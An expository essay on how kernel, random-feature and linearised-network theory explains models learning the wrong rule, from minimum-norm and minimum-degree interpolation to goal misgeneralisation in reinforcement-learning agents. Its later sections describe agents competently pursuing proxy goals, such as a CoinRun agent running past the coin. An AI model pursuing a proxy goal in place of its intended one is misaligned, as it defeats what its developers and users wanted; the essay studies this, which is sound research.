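# What random-feature and kernel models can and cannot show about misgeneralisation in deep networks

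## Kernel models, random-feature models and three ways of generalising wrongly

A machine-learning model generalises when it applies a rule learned from its training examples to new inputs. It misgeneralises when it fits the training examples well but applies the wrong rule elsewhere. The examples alone rarely determine which rule the model learns, because many rules fit any finite set of data, so the outcome also depends on the model or the training procedure. A deep network is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input by adjustable weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function. Gradient descent changes all the weights together, in small steps that reduce the training error. The equations describing this process can rarely be solved analytically, so researchers mostly find out which rule a network learns by training it and examining the result.

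Kernel models, random-feature models and linearised networks each use a list of input features that training doesn't change, and learn only how much weight to put on each feature. We call them fixed-feature models. Theorists can often compute the errors of these simpler models exactly, and under some conditions a very wide deep network becomes one. But deep networks owe much of their success to features that do change during training, so results about fixed-feature models may not apply to them.

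### Kernel regression and random features

A kernel k(x, x′) is a similarity measure: it takes two inputs and returns a number. It also fixes a space of functions, namely those one can build by adding weighted copies of k(xᵢ, ·), and a norm ‖f‖ that measures how costly each function is to build. Kernel ridge regression searches this space for the function that minimises

Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + δ‖f‖²

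over the training pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ). The number δ, the ridge, sets the price of a large norm. The search reduces to linear algebra, and the answer is

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + δI)⁻¹ y.

Here K is the matrix of similarities among the training inputs, k(x) lists the similarities between a new input x and each training input, I is the identity matrix and y holds the labels. As δ shrinks to zero, the function passes through every training point (provided K has an inverse), and it has the smallest norm of all the functions in the space that do so. The norm therefore determines which of the equally well-fitting functions is selected, and the choice of kernel fixes the norm before any labels are seen.

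A random-feature model looks more like a neural network. It has two layers,

f(x) = φ(Vx)·θ,

where V is a matrix of random numbers, φ is a nonlinear function such as tanh that acts on each entry of Vx, and θ holds the output weights. V stays frozen and training adjusts only θ. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, use this model because its number of parameters p can grow while the data stay the same, which lets them study over-parameterisation, the condition of having more trainable parameters than training examples. With a ridge δ on θ the solution is again explicit:

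θ = Φᵀ (ΦΦᵀ + δI)⁻¹ y,

where row i of Φ is φ(Vxᵢ). Put this back into f and the product φ(Vx)·φ(Vx′) turns up everywhere that k(x, x′) stood before. A random-feature model is therefore kernel ridge regression with a slightly random kernel. The randomness fades as p grows: by the law of large numbers the product, divided by p, settles on a fixed function of x and x′. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, took this as their starting point for treating whole networks in the same way.

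### The kernel inside a network

Write f(x; w) for the output of a network with weights w, and w₀ for the random weights it starts from. Close to w₀, a first-order expansion gives

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀),

where ∇f collects the derivatives of the output with respect to every weight. The right-hand side is the linearised network. It is linear in the weights but still a nonlinear function of the input x, often a very complicated one. It is also a fixed-feature model: its features are the entries of ∇f(x; w₀), one for each weight.

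The kernel appears once one follows a single training step. On the squared error (with the customary factor of one half), gradient descent with learning rate η moves the weights by −η Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ). To first order, the output at any input x then moves by

−η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

The function Θ is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. An error on training example xᵢ shifts the prediction at x in proportion to the inner product of the network's gradients at the two points. *Lazy vs hasty* (George, Lajoie and Baratin, 2022) gives the same derivation for a general loss, and it holds for any network at any moment of training. It does not establish whether Θ stays constant, since the gradients depend on the weights, which change during training. In the random-feature model, Θ is constant because only the output weights are trained, and the derivatives with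 respect to them are φ(Vx), which never changes.

Jacot and colleagues proved that Θ also stays fixed while a full network trains, provided the network is fully connected, each layer's signal is divided by the square root of the preceding layer's width, and the widths go to infinity. In that limit Θ is no longer random and depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the spread of the initial weights. A network trained to convergence on squared error then computes the kernel regression solution with Θ as its kernel, plus a term from its random initial function that is zero on the training inputs. Their simulations show finite networks approaching this limit as width increases. After 200 training steps, the kernel of a network 500 neurons wide had visibly inflated, while at a width of 10,000 it had hardly changed.

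### Which patterns come first

A fixed kernel makes the course of training easy to describe, because it splits functions into patterns that the model learns independently of each other. A pattern ψ is an eigenfunction of the kernel, with eigenvalue λ, if

∫ k(x, x′) ψ(x′) p(x′) dx′ = λψ(x).

Averaging the pattern ψ over the training distribution p, weighted by the kernel, returns ψ multiplied by λ. Because the integral includes p, the patterns depend on both the kernel and the distribution of training inputs.

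The model's error, the difference between f and the target function, can be written as a sum of eigenfunctions. If the loss averages over the examples, each gradient step multiplies the error along an eigenfunction by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the eigenvalue. After t small steps, a fraction of about exp(−ηλt) remains. The error therefore shrinks quickly along eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues and slowly along the others, possibly too slowly to disappear before training ends. Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest eigenvalues for 512 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and got 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first eigenfunction is nearly constant. The error along the second takes about 42 times as long to shrink by the same factor.

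Eigenvalues also ration what a model can learn from limited data. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, average over all possible training sets of P examples and find that the fitted function contains a fraction

Pλ / (Pλ + κ)

of each pattern in the target. The number κ is common to all patterns and follows from the ridge, the sample size and the full list of eigenvalues. A pattern whose eigenvalue is nine times κ/P comes out 90% learned, and one at a ninth of κ/P only 10% learned. They derived the formula with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not rigorous, though in their simulations it predicted average errors well even with very few examples.

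This ordering is called spectral bias. With common kernels, the large eigenvalues belong to smooth, slowly varying patterns, so people often describe spectral bias as a bias towards simple functions. Ordinary deep networks show something similar. George and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks trained on a sum of sine waves learned the low frequencies first.

Whether a pattern is simple depends on the kernel and the data distribution, so a claim that networks latch on to "the simple feature" means little unless it specifies both. As an example, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) fits a curve on the interval from −1 to 1 with Legendre polynomials, a standard family with one member per degree. The polynomial of degree n has eigenvalue 2/(2n + 1), so the constant has eigenvalue 2 and the tenth-degree polynomial 2/21. Fitting a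 tenth-degree pattern of a given size therefore takes 21 times as much squared weight as fitting a constant of that size. When there are more polynomials than data points, the minimum-norm fit uses low degrees as far as it can and high degrees for the remainder. But the factor of 21 comes from the conventional scaling of the polynomials. The paper also rescales them, which changes the strength of the preference for low degrees even though the set of available curves stays the same.

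### Lazy and rich training

Infinite width is one way to hold the tangent kernel still. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that there is a much more general one. Take any differentiable model, subtract its initial output, and multiply what is left by a number α:

f_α(x) = α (f(x; w) − f(x; w₀)).

Dividing the loss by α² keeps training at a comparable speed. If α is large, the inner function f needs to change by only about 1/α to produce a given change in the output αf. The weights therefore also move only about 1/α, and the gradients barely change over such a short distance.

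A model with a single weight shows the size of the effect. Let f = w², start at w₀ = 1, and suppose the scaled output αf has to rise by 1. With α = 1, the weight must grow to about 1.41, which increases the derivative 2w by 41%. With α = 100, the weight only has to reach about 1.005 and the derivative grows by half a per cent, so the linear approximation is almost exact. Chizat and colleagues prove more generally that, over a fixed training time, both the distance the weights travel and the gap between the outputs of the true and linearised models shrink in proportion to 1/α.

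Training is lazy when the tangent kernel barely changes, and the network then acts as a fixed-feature model. In the rich, or feature-learning, regime, the internal features adapt to the task. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the contrast with a network of 200 hidden neurons trained to imitate a network of three. With α = 0.1, the neurons' weights grew and gathered around the three directions that mattered. With α = 30, they stayed almost where they began, but the loss still fell. A lazy network therefore does learn, but its eigenfunctions and eigenvalues were set before training on any labels. A rich network's kernel shifts towards the target during training, and the order in which the network learns patterns can change as a result. One wide image classifier reached 89.7% accuracy with ordinary training, but only 61.7% when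 Chizat and colleagues forced it to be lazy.

Whether a wide network is lazy depends on how its output is scaled, and the theorem of Jacot and colleagues relies on a particular scaling. Suppose a two-layer network sums the contributions of m neurons and multiplies the sum by a scale factor. Chizat and colleagues show that if the factor is 1/√m, the network becomes lazy as m grows. If it is 1/m, each neuron contributes so little that the neurons' weights must change substantially to change the output, however large m is. This second case is the mean-field limit, which the survey *Deep learning* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021) describes as "essentially different behavior" from the linear regime.

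Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended the point to deep networks. They considered a family of rules for how initial weights, multipliers and learning rates scale with width. They proved that, for training times that do not grow with the width, every rule under which training neither diverges nor stalls has an infinite-width limit that either learns features or follows kernel gradient descent, but not both. The standard parametrisation, the default in common software, gives a kernel limit because it stays stable at large width only if the learning rate shrinks as one over the width. Their alternative, the maximal update parametrisation, gives a limit that learns features. On Word2Vec, an early method for turning words into vectors, the kernel limit left the vectors essentially random, while the infinitely wide feature-learning network outperformed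 the finite ones. According to Simon and colleagues, it is "now widely accepted that infinite-width neural networks can learn features".

A network can learn features in practice even if its theoretical limit is lazy. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) notes that practical networks with the standard parametrisation do learn features, and suggests this is plausibly because they have finite width and train with larger steps than the limit allows. We can tell which regime a particular network is in by considering its initialisation scale, learning rate and width together, or by measuring whether its tangent kernel changed during training.

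### Three ways to go wrong

Suppose each input has two parts, a core feature c that determines the label and a spurious feature s that merely accompanies it in the training data. Bombari and Mondelli's example is a photograph of a boat on blue water. The boat makes the label "boat" correct, and the blue background is only common in such pictures. To measure how far a trained model f relies on the background, they keep s, replace the core feature with an unrelated one c̃ (a truck, say), and compute

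Cov(f(c̃, s), g),

where g is the label of the original picture. A model that ignores the background scores zero. A positive score means that the output still leans towards "boat" with no boat in the picture.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs while the rule from input to label stays the same. A model might learn to tell handwritten eights from nines on an even mix of images, and then be tested on images in which certain awkward shapes are far more common. The correct labels don't change, but errors on those shapes now contribute more to the average error. Canatar and colleagues write p for the training distribution and p̃ for the test distribution, and study the squared error averaged over p̃. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) computes this error exactly for random-feature models in the limit of high-dimensional data.

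These two failures overlap. Pasting a truck on to blue water is a covariate shift, because it changes which inputs occur but not the labelling rule. Reliance on a spurious feature is a property of the trained model, and the right shift in the inputs exposes that reliance. Bombari and Mondelli quantify the connection. Suppose outputs and labels are scaled to mean zero and variance one, and let C be the covariance above. An output that correlates C with the label of the old picture can correlate at most √(1 − C²) with the independent label of the new one, so the squared error on recombined pictures is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²). With C = 0.6, the error is at least 0.4, compared with a label variance of 1.

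Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system acts competently in new conditions but pursues an aim other than the intended one. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated agent with rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, alongside an expert bot that knew the order. They then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent steered around the obstacles and followed the new bot, collecting repeated penalties even though it could observe them. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was also a failure to generalise, but one of capability rather than competent pursuit of a wrong aim.

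Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by two conditions. In the new setting, the system must still have the capabilities that the intended goal requires, and its behaviour must fit some other goal instead. They provisionally count a system as capable of a task if it would need only a little tuning to do it, compared with learning it from scratch. Behaviour fits a goal if it performs well at that goal without further tuning, whether or not the system represents the goal internally or desires it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) attributes the problem to proxy goals, which call for much the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour later.

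The distinction between aim and capability matters in practice. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with learned models of the world and of reward. Improving the world model reduces the agent's capability failures, but if the reward model is biased, it also lets the agent plan more competently towards the wrong end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, including an agent that still handled its game levels skilfully but no longer went for the coin. It acknowledges, however, that the two kinds of failure are difficult to separate in supervised learning, where a model maps inputs to labels. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds that in real settings a wrong goal will often bring capability failures with it,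 and judges the empirical evidence for goal misgeneralisation at the time to be weak.

The first two failures can be defined for any function from inputs to outputs, including a kernel regression. Defining them takes only the function, one or two distributions, and an error measure. The third also requires notions of competence and aim, and the notion of competence fits fixed-feature models poorly. Under the provisional definition, competence shows up as a head start when the system has to learn something new. Training doesn't change a fixed-feature model's features, so its only head start is that its current output may already be close to the new target. Yang and Hu make the related observation that pretraining in the kernel limit yields essentially the same features as the random initial network.

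Such models can still address part of goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues consider two settings of a model's parameters that both score well in training but behave differently on the test data. They say that the model's inductive biases and chance determine which one training produces. In a fixed-feature model, the inductive bias is towards the solution with the smallest norm, which one can calculate from the kernel and the data.

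A solvable model is useful for understanding deep networks if it predicts which wrong rule a network will learn, how strongly the network will rely on it, and whether more data, a different ridge penalty, more parameters or a different mix of training inputs would change either. These predictions must also hold in networks whose features change during training.

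## Which rule a fixed-feature model picks when several fit the training data

Consider a linear model with two features and labels of +1 and −1. The intended feature equals the label. The other feature, a proxy, has the same sign as the label in every training example but is twice as large. Listing the proxy first, every training input is either (2, 1) with label +1 or (−2, −1) with label −1. If w₁ and w₂ are the weights on the two features, the model fits all the data whenever

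2w₁ + w₂ = 1.

The weights (w₁, w₂) = (0, 1) use only the intended feature, (0.5, 0) use only the proxy, and infinitely many mixtures of the two fit just as well. These solutions form a line, and the smallest-norm solution is the point on it closest to the origin, (0.4, 0.2). Its squared norm is 0.2, compared with 0.25 for the proxy alone and 1 for the intended feature alone.

On the input (−2, 1), where the features conflict, the intended answer is +1, but the model outputs −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6. Both features fit the training labels equally well. The proxy dominates because it is larger, so a given change in the output needs less weight on it.

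The general form follows from the same calculation. Write s and c for the signs of the proxy and the intended feature, and let the features themselves be √λ₁·s and √λ₂·c. A function as + bc then has squared norm a²/λ₁ + b²/λ₂, and fitting the training data requires a + b = 1. The norm is smallest when

a = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂) and b = λ₂ / (λ₁ + λ₂).

When two rules coincide on the training data, each rule's share of the fit is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of the two eigenvalues. In the example, the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, so the shares are 80% and 20%. With three or more such rules, the sum includes all their eigenvalues.

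These are eigenvalues over a distribution in which the two features vary independently. On the training distribution the features form a single pattern, with eigenvalue 4 + 1 = 5, so spectral bias cannot make the model learn one before the other. Starting from zero, the two weights grow in the ratio 2:1 from the first gradient step. Stopping early or adding more data of the same kind doesn't change this ratio, and neither does a ridge penalty, which shrinks both weights by the same factor.

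Encoding the inputs differently can change which rule wins, because the outcome depends on how strongly the features represent each rule and how many times they repeat it. If we multiply the intended feature by three, its eigenvalue rises to 9 and its share to 9/13, which is enough to give the right sign on conflicting inputs. Four identical copies of the original intended feature would have a combined eigenvalue of 4, which ties with the proxy.

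Training examples in which the features conflict also help, but slowly. Suppose 2% of the examples are of this kind, with labels that follow the intended feature. Only the weights (0, 1) now fit all the training data, so the minimum-norm interpolator is exactly right, however rare the conflicts are. Gradient descent takes a long time to reach these weights because the training distribution now has two patterns with very different eigenvalues, about 4.94 and 0.064. Once the model has fitted the first pattern, its mean squared training error is only about 0.05, yet it still outputs roughly −0.6 on conflicting inputs. The remaining error takes about 78 times as long as the first pattern's error to shrink by the same factor.

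### Products of bits

With two features we could choose the eigenvalues by hand, but in a random-feature model the architecture determines them. They are easiest to calculate when the inputs are strings of d bits, each +1 or −1. Every function on such strings is a unique weighted sum of monomials, which are products of distinct bits such as x₁ or x₁x₂. The degree of a monomial is the number of bits in it.

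Suppose the target is x₁x₂ but every training example has x₂ = 1, so x₁ fits the data equally well. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022) introduced this set-up, in which one bit is frozen in training and varies freely in testing, in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*. They showed that a preference for small norms does not by itself favour the simpler rule. If the norm is the sum of squared coefficients, every monomial has the same eigenvalue, and the smallest-norm fit splits each coefficient equally between the versions of its monomial with and without the frozen bit. In their worked example, this fit had half the error of one that used only the lower-degree versions.

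A random-feature model limits the weight on high-degree monomials more tightly than on low-degree ones. If the random weights in a feature φ(w·x + b) have variance 1/d, the feature's average squared size is bounded, and that size is divided among all the monomials. There are roughly dᵏ/k! monomials of degree k, and the random weights treat them alike, so each can receive only about 1/dᵏ. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove this bound in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*. They also show that, with infinitely many features, the kernel has no cross terms between different monomials, so the monomials are its eigenfunctions.

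For x₁ and x₁x₂ the eigenvalues are therefore of order 1/d and 1/d². If we set the constants to one, the simpler rule's share is

(1/d) / (1/d + 1/d²) = d / (d + 1).

With d = 15 bits, the fitted function is (15/16)x₁ + (1/16)x₁x₂. When x₂ switches to −1, the model outputs 0.875x₁, but the correct answer is −x₁. As d grows, the weight on x₁ approaches one.

### Minimum-degree interpolation

Abbe and colleagues prove a theorem that extends this calculation to any set of missing bit combinations. Among the functions that fit the seen data, the minimum-degree interpolator is the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients at the highest degree. If functions tie at that degree, the sums at the next degree down break the tie, and so on. There is always exactly one minimum-degree interpolator.

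Their example is a majority vote of three people, (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2, trained on data in which the first two people never both vote −1. The minimum-degree interpolator is

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2.

The rule the model picks agrees with the majority function on every combination in the training data, but it has degree two, while the majority function has degree three. If the first two voters choose −1 and the third chooses +1, the rule outputs +1, even though the majority chose −1.

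The theorem assumes that the target depends on a fixed number P of bits while the total number d grows, and that the training data cover every string outside the missing region. The model must fit these data with the smallest-norm output weights, which are the weights gradient descent finds when it starts from zero. The nonlinearity must respond to every degree k up to P about as strongly as the 1/dᵏ bound allows. The number of random features goes to infinity first, then d. Under these conditions, the learned function converges to the minimum-degree interpolator.

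A coefficient g on a monomial of degree k adds g² divided by the eigenvalue, or about g²dᵏ, to the squared norm. When d is very large, removing a little degree-three weight lowers the squared norm by more than any fixed amount of extra degree-two weight raises it, so the solution reduces the weight on the highest-degree terms first.

The condition on the nonlinearity matters in practice because the common ReLU function, max(0, z), responds only weakly to odd degrees from three upwards. Abbe and colleagues trained random-feature models on x₀x₁x₂ + x₀x₃x₄x₅ with x₀ frozen at 1. With the nonlinearity (1 + z)⁶, the model dropped x₀ from both terms, as the theorem predicts. With ReLU, it dropped x₀ from the first term but gave x₃x₄x₅ and x₀x₃x₄x₅ equal coefficients. The share formula gives an even split when the two eigenvalues are similar, and for ReLU the lower bounds on both are of order 1/d⁴.

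A low-degree rule can also make very large errors on inputs unlike the training data. Suppose the target is the product of ten bits, each +1 or −1, and the training strings contain at most four −1s. Abbe and colleagues prove that the squared test error of the minimum-degree interpolator is more than C(9, 4)² = 126² = 15,876, even though the target is always +1 or −1. They offer this as an explanation of why networks trained on short problems often fail on longer ones.

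### The same tasks in trained networks

The theorem covers random-feature models, but Abbe and colleagues ran the same tasks on an encoder-only Transformer, using 15-bit strings. One target was x₀x₁, with the combination (−1, −1) missing from the training data. The minimum-degree interpolator is x₀ + x₁ − 1, which outputs −3 on the missing combination instead of +1. Another target was x₀x₁ − 1.25x₁x₂ + 1.5x₂x₀, with training only on strings where x₀x₁x₂ = 1. Its minimum-degree interpolator is x₂ − 1.25x₀ + 1.5x₁, which equals the negative of the target on every unseen string. Averaged over ten runs, both the Transformer and the random-feature model learned functions very close to the minimum-degree interpolator.

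Other networks followed it less closely. A fully connected network with four hidden layers and a two-layer network with mean-field scaling both kept some weight on the higher-degree terms, and large learning rates could increase that weight. Transformers with a causal mask, which lets each position use only earlier ones, were less consistent. One without positional encoding, trained on x₀x₁ with x₀ frozen, learned 0.45x₁ + 0.55x₀x₁. With x₁ frozen instead, it learned almost pure x₀. Six of the eight placements the researchers tried still gave a mostly low-degree solution. A normal Transformer could also nearly recover a product of four bits with one bit frozen if the input contained no other bits, but adding a few irrelevant bits brought back the lower-degree rule.

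The random-feature calculation therefore predicts what a standard Transformer does on these tasks, but it doesn't establish that the Transformer does it for the same reason. A feature-learning network can reach a similar solution through a different mechanism. Abbe and colleagues prove that certain deep linear networks with small initial weights barely use a frozen bit, whereas linear regression would split the fit between that bit and the constant.

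A more recent experiment shows that changing a model's architecture can change how it generalises. Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, retested the product of two bits with one combination missing from the training data. Over five runs, the default Transformer was right on every seen string and wrong on every unseen one. A Transformer's attention layer controls which positions interact. When they added a trainable mask to this layer, initialised to favour interaction between the two relevant bits, accuracy on the unseen strings rose to 100%. When they instead encoded the same pattern in the layer's initial weights, training erased it and accuracy on the unseen strings stayed at zero.

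Designing the mask required knowing which bits the target multiplies, just as enlarging the intended feature by hand in the two-feature example requires knowing which feature is intended. Results also depend more on chance than the product task suggests. On the three-person majority vote, the default Transformer averaged 60% on the unseen strings, with a standard deviation of 22 points between runs.

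### Inputs with more than two values

Minimum degree stops being a reliable guide once inputs can take more than two values. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, give a very simple counterexample. The target is the constant 1, and the input x₁ equals 1 throughout training. The lowest-degree fit is the constant itself. But if every other input takes at least three values, a random-feature model with the nonlinearity (1 + z)² converges to

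(2/5)x₁ + 3/5.

The share formula explains these fractions. Each random feature contains a sum of squared inputs. When all the inputs are ±1, their squares are 1, so the model can use this sum to produce a constant with very little weight. When the inputs take three or more values, the squares vary, and the model must use some weight to cancel that variation. In the kernel for this nonlinearity, for large d, the constant has an effective eigenvalue of 6/d and x₁ has one of 4/d, so their shares are 6/10 and 4/10.

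The nonlinearity strongly affects which rule the model picks. Pushkin and colleagues trained models with 1,024 random features on this task, using 15 real-valued inputs. They tried ordinary random weights, with variance 1/d, and very small ones. The table lists each model's coefficient on x₁, which is zero in the minimum-degree solution.

| Nonlinearity | Ordinary random weights | Very small random weights |
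|---|---|---|
| (1 + z)² | 0.374 | 0.001 |
| ReLU | 0.431 | 0.430 |
| ReLU minus 1 | 0.217 | −0.001 |
| Softplus (a smooth ReLU) | 0.208 | −0.001 |
| Sigmoid | 0.007 | −0.001 |

The right-hand column fits another theorem by Pushkin and colleagues. If the number of inputs stays fixed and the random weights shrink towards zero, a model with a polynomial nonlinearity converges to a fit of the lowest possible degree, provided none of the polynomial's coefficients is zero. They conjecture that ReLU fails to do this because it is zero at zero, which breaks the corresponding condition. They also recover the minimum-degree result with ordinary weights by encoding the possible values of an input as equally spaced points on the unit circle in the complex plane. The values +1 and −1 are the two-point case, which explains why the model learns a minimum-degree function on bits.

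Transformers depart from minimum degree too. Pushkin and colleagues trained one on the product x₁x₂ with inputs −1, 0 and 1, using only examples in which at least one of the two factors was 1. The minimum-degree fit is x₁ + x₂ − 1. The coefficients instead settled close to those of a polynomial of degree four,

½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²).

This polynomial equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂ on all nine pairs of inputs. Most people would call that a simple rule, but measured by polynomial degree it is more complicated than a linear one. At a learning rate ten times lower, the coefficients were still changing after six million steps, but they did not appear to be approaching the linear fit either. On the constant target, however, a Transformer with five possible input values did learn the constant.

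With ±1 inputs and a suitable nonlinearity, a rule's degree is a good substitute for the eigenvalues when predicting which rule the model picks. For other inputs, the prediction has to use the eigenvalues themselves.

### Going right and going to the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles. Touching the coin earned a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ended the episode. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers trained the agent from screen images on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, then moved the coin to random reachable positions. The agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

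"Go right" and "go to the coin" earn the same reward in training, much as the two features in the opening example give the same labels. An agent can go right while paying little attention to the image, but to go to the coin it must find a small object and compare that object's position with its own. With common kernels, "go right" would therefore probably have the larger eigenvalue, which may explain why the agent learns it. However, the researchers measured only behaviour, and the analogy remains qualitative without the two eigenvalues for CoinRun's images.

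Two of the results fit the analogy fairly well. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often in testing, and randomising more levels helped further. They also calculated how often a policy that ignored the coin would miss it. Even the agent trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than that. The coin may therefore have had a small influence on this agent's behaviour, as the intended feature does in the 80:20 mixture.

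A third result shows that one set of features can support more than one proxy. The agent's actor, which chose moves, and its critic, which estimated future reward, shared the same image-processing layers. In a test on 950 images, the critic gave high values to the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall, but the actor kept going through the wall in all 114 cases where it got there. The actor's behaviour was therefore consistent with "move right", while the critic's estimates fitted "reach the wall".

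Brown and Young (2026) have since compared features much more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach objects such as a red cross in small mazes, in one or two stages of three million steps. They then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects and recorded which one it reached first. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs, so the agents' preferences were fairly consistent, even between objects they had not seen in training. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour. But in an earlier maze experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, colour had more influence than shape, and an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature is stronger evidently depends on the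 objects and the training set-up.

Brown and Young predict such preferences with a model that has only a few variables, whose evolution they interpret as repeated projection onto hyperplanes. The solution in the two-feature example is likewise the projection of the starting weights (0, 0) onto the line 2w₁ + w₂ = 1, and a second stage of training would project from the weights the first stage reached. Suppose the first stage contains only the proxy, so that the weights become (0.5, 0). If the second stage contains both features together, those weights already fit the data, and the intended feature's weight stays at 0. If the first stage instead contains both features and the second only the intended one, the weights end at (0.4, 1), with the proxy's weight unchanged by the second stage.

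Brown and Young observed milder versions of both effects. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, and a feature shared by both goals hindered learning of the new one. This is good evidence that a small linear model can describe how deep reinforcement-learning agents divide credit between features. But Brown and Young infer the strength of the features from the agents' behaviour, whereas a kernel would give it before training.

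### What the analogy leaves out

A regression model has no capabilities separate from its goal. Its output of −0.6 is a wrong answer, and a model that had broken down could produce the same number. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes competent pursuit of the wrong goal from breakdown by looking at whole sequences of actions. It compares how probable a sequence is under a mixture of goal-seeking policies and under a mixture of arbitrary ones. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward but its behaviour is more probable under the goal-seeking mixture. In a test on artificial paths through a grid, paths that led efficiently to the wrong place had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-seeking policy, compared with 0.067 for paths from a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere. This test cannot be applied to a single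 regression output, because it contains no sequence of actions.

An agent also converts scores into actions, which can hide how close the scores were. If moving towards the coin scores −0.6 and the agent always takes the higher-scoring action, it moves away from the coin every time, just as it would if the score were −0.01. An agent whose scores come from an 80:20 mixture of two rules can therefore act as if it used only one of them.

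Regression theory takes the input distribution as given, but in reinforcement learning the policy affects which inputs it receives. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an agent gains points by collecting apples, loses them when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields that destroy the monsters. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were valuable. In longer episodes the agent often destroyed all the monsters, which shifted the input distribution, and then kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. A kernel's eigenfunctions depend on the input distribution, so in reinforcement learning they would change as the policy changed, even if the features did not.

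The most serious gap is that the two-feature model already has a feature for the intended rule. A fixed-feature model of CoinRun would need some combination of its features to represent the coin's position relative to the agent. If no such combination existed, the rule would have an eigenvalue of zero, and the model could not learn it from any number of examples with randomly placed coins. If the combination existed but required a huge norm, the rule's share would be negligible until the model could not fit the training data without it. For inputs made of bits, Abbe and colleagues show that a random-feature model needs a squared norm of at least order dᵏ to learn a degree-k monomial, which is very large when the input is an image with thousands of pixels. A deep network can build a coin detector during training, which can change the eigenvalues that determine which rule it picks.

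### Proofs that leave out the learner's features

One can also prove results about proxy goals without modelling features. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* treats the learner as a procedure that finds some nearly optimal policy, and considers which policies such a procedure could return. It divides the levels of a game into two kinds. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return on the true goal. Distinguishing levels make up a fraction α of the training levels and a larger fraction β of the deployment levels.

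The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and training stops within ε of the best possible average. If α is no greater than ε, some policy meets this standard in training, pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, and falls more than βC short of the best return on the true goal. Such a policy exists because one that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, and so at most α on average.

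The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. The paper states that it characterises the possibility of goal misgeneralisation "rather than modeling inductive bias". If the two goals always agree in training, pursuing either one is optimal, and the theorem doesn't predict which one the model will learn. The share formula does, but it assumes that the features are known and fixed. Both approaches apply to the version of the two-feature example with 2% conflicting data, where a model that stops training at an error of 0.05 is close to optimal on average but still follows the proxy when the features conflict.

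The second theorem covers a different training objective, minimax regret. A policy's regret on a level is the best possible return minus the return it gets. An adversary picks the levels on which the policy has the most regret, and the policy is trained to minimise that regret. If the policy can observe which level it is in, some policy has zero regret on every level, so any policy within ε of the minimax optimum has regret of at most ε on every distribution of levels, including the one in deployment. This holds for any proxy goal and any inductive bias, provided that training gets that close to the optimum.

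In practice, the guarantee requires that distinguishing levels be available for training and that the reward be correct in them. CoinRun with the coin always at the end meets neither requirement unless someone can generate levels with the coin elsewhere. In the two-feature example, the requirements are conflicting inputs with correct labels, and a minimum-norm fit needs only one such input.

The paper's experiments on three maze games, with α ranging from 0.00001 to 0.1, show how far practical methods fall short of the ideal. The strongest method combined an adversary that could edit levels with an exact calculation of the best possible return, and it was very robust at every α. When the best return was instead estimated from past attempts, the method did worse than ordinary training in a game about collecting keys to open chests, because high returns were so rare in that game's distinguishing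 levels that the adversary's regret estimates were misleading.

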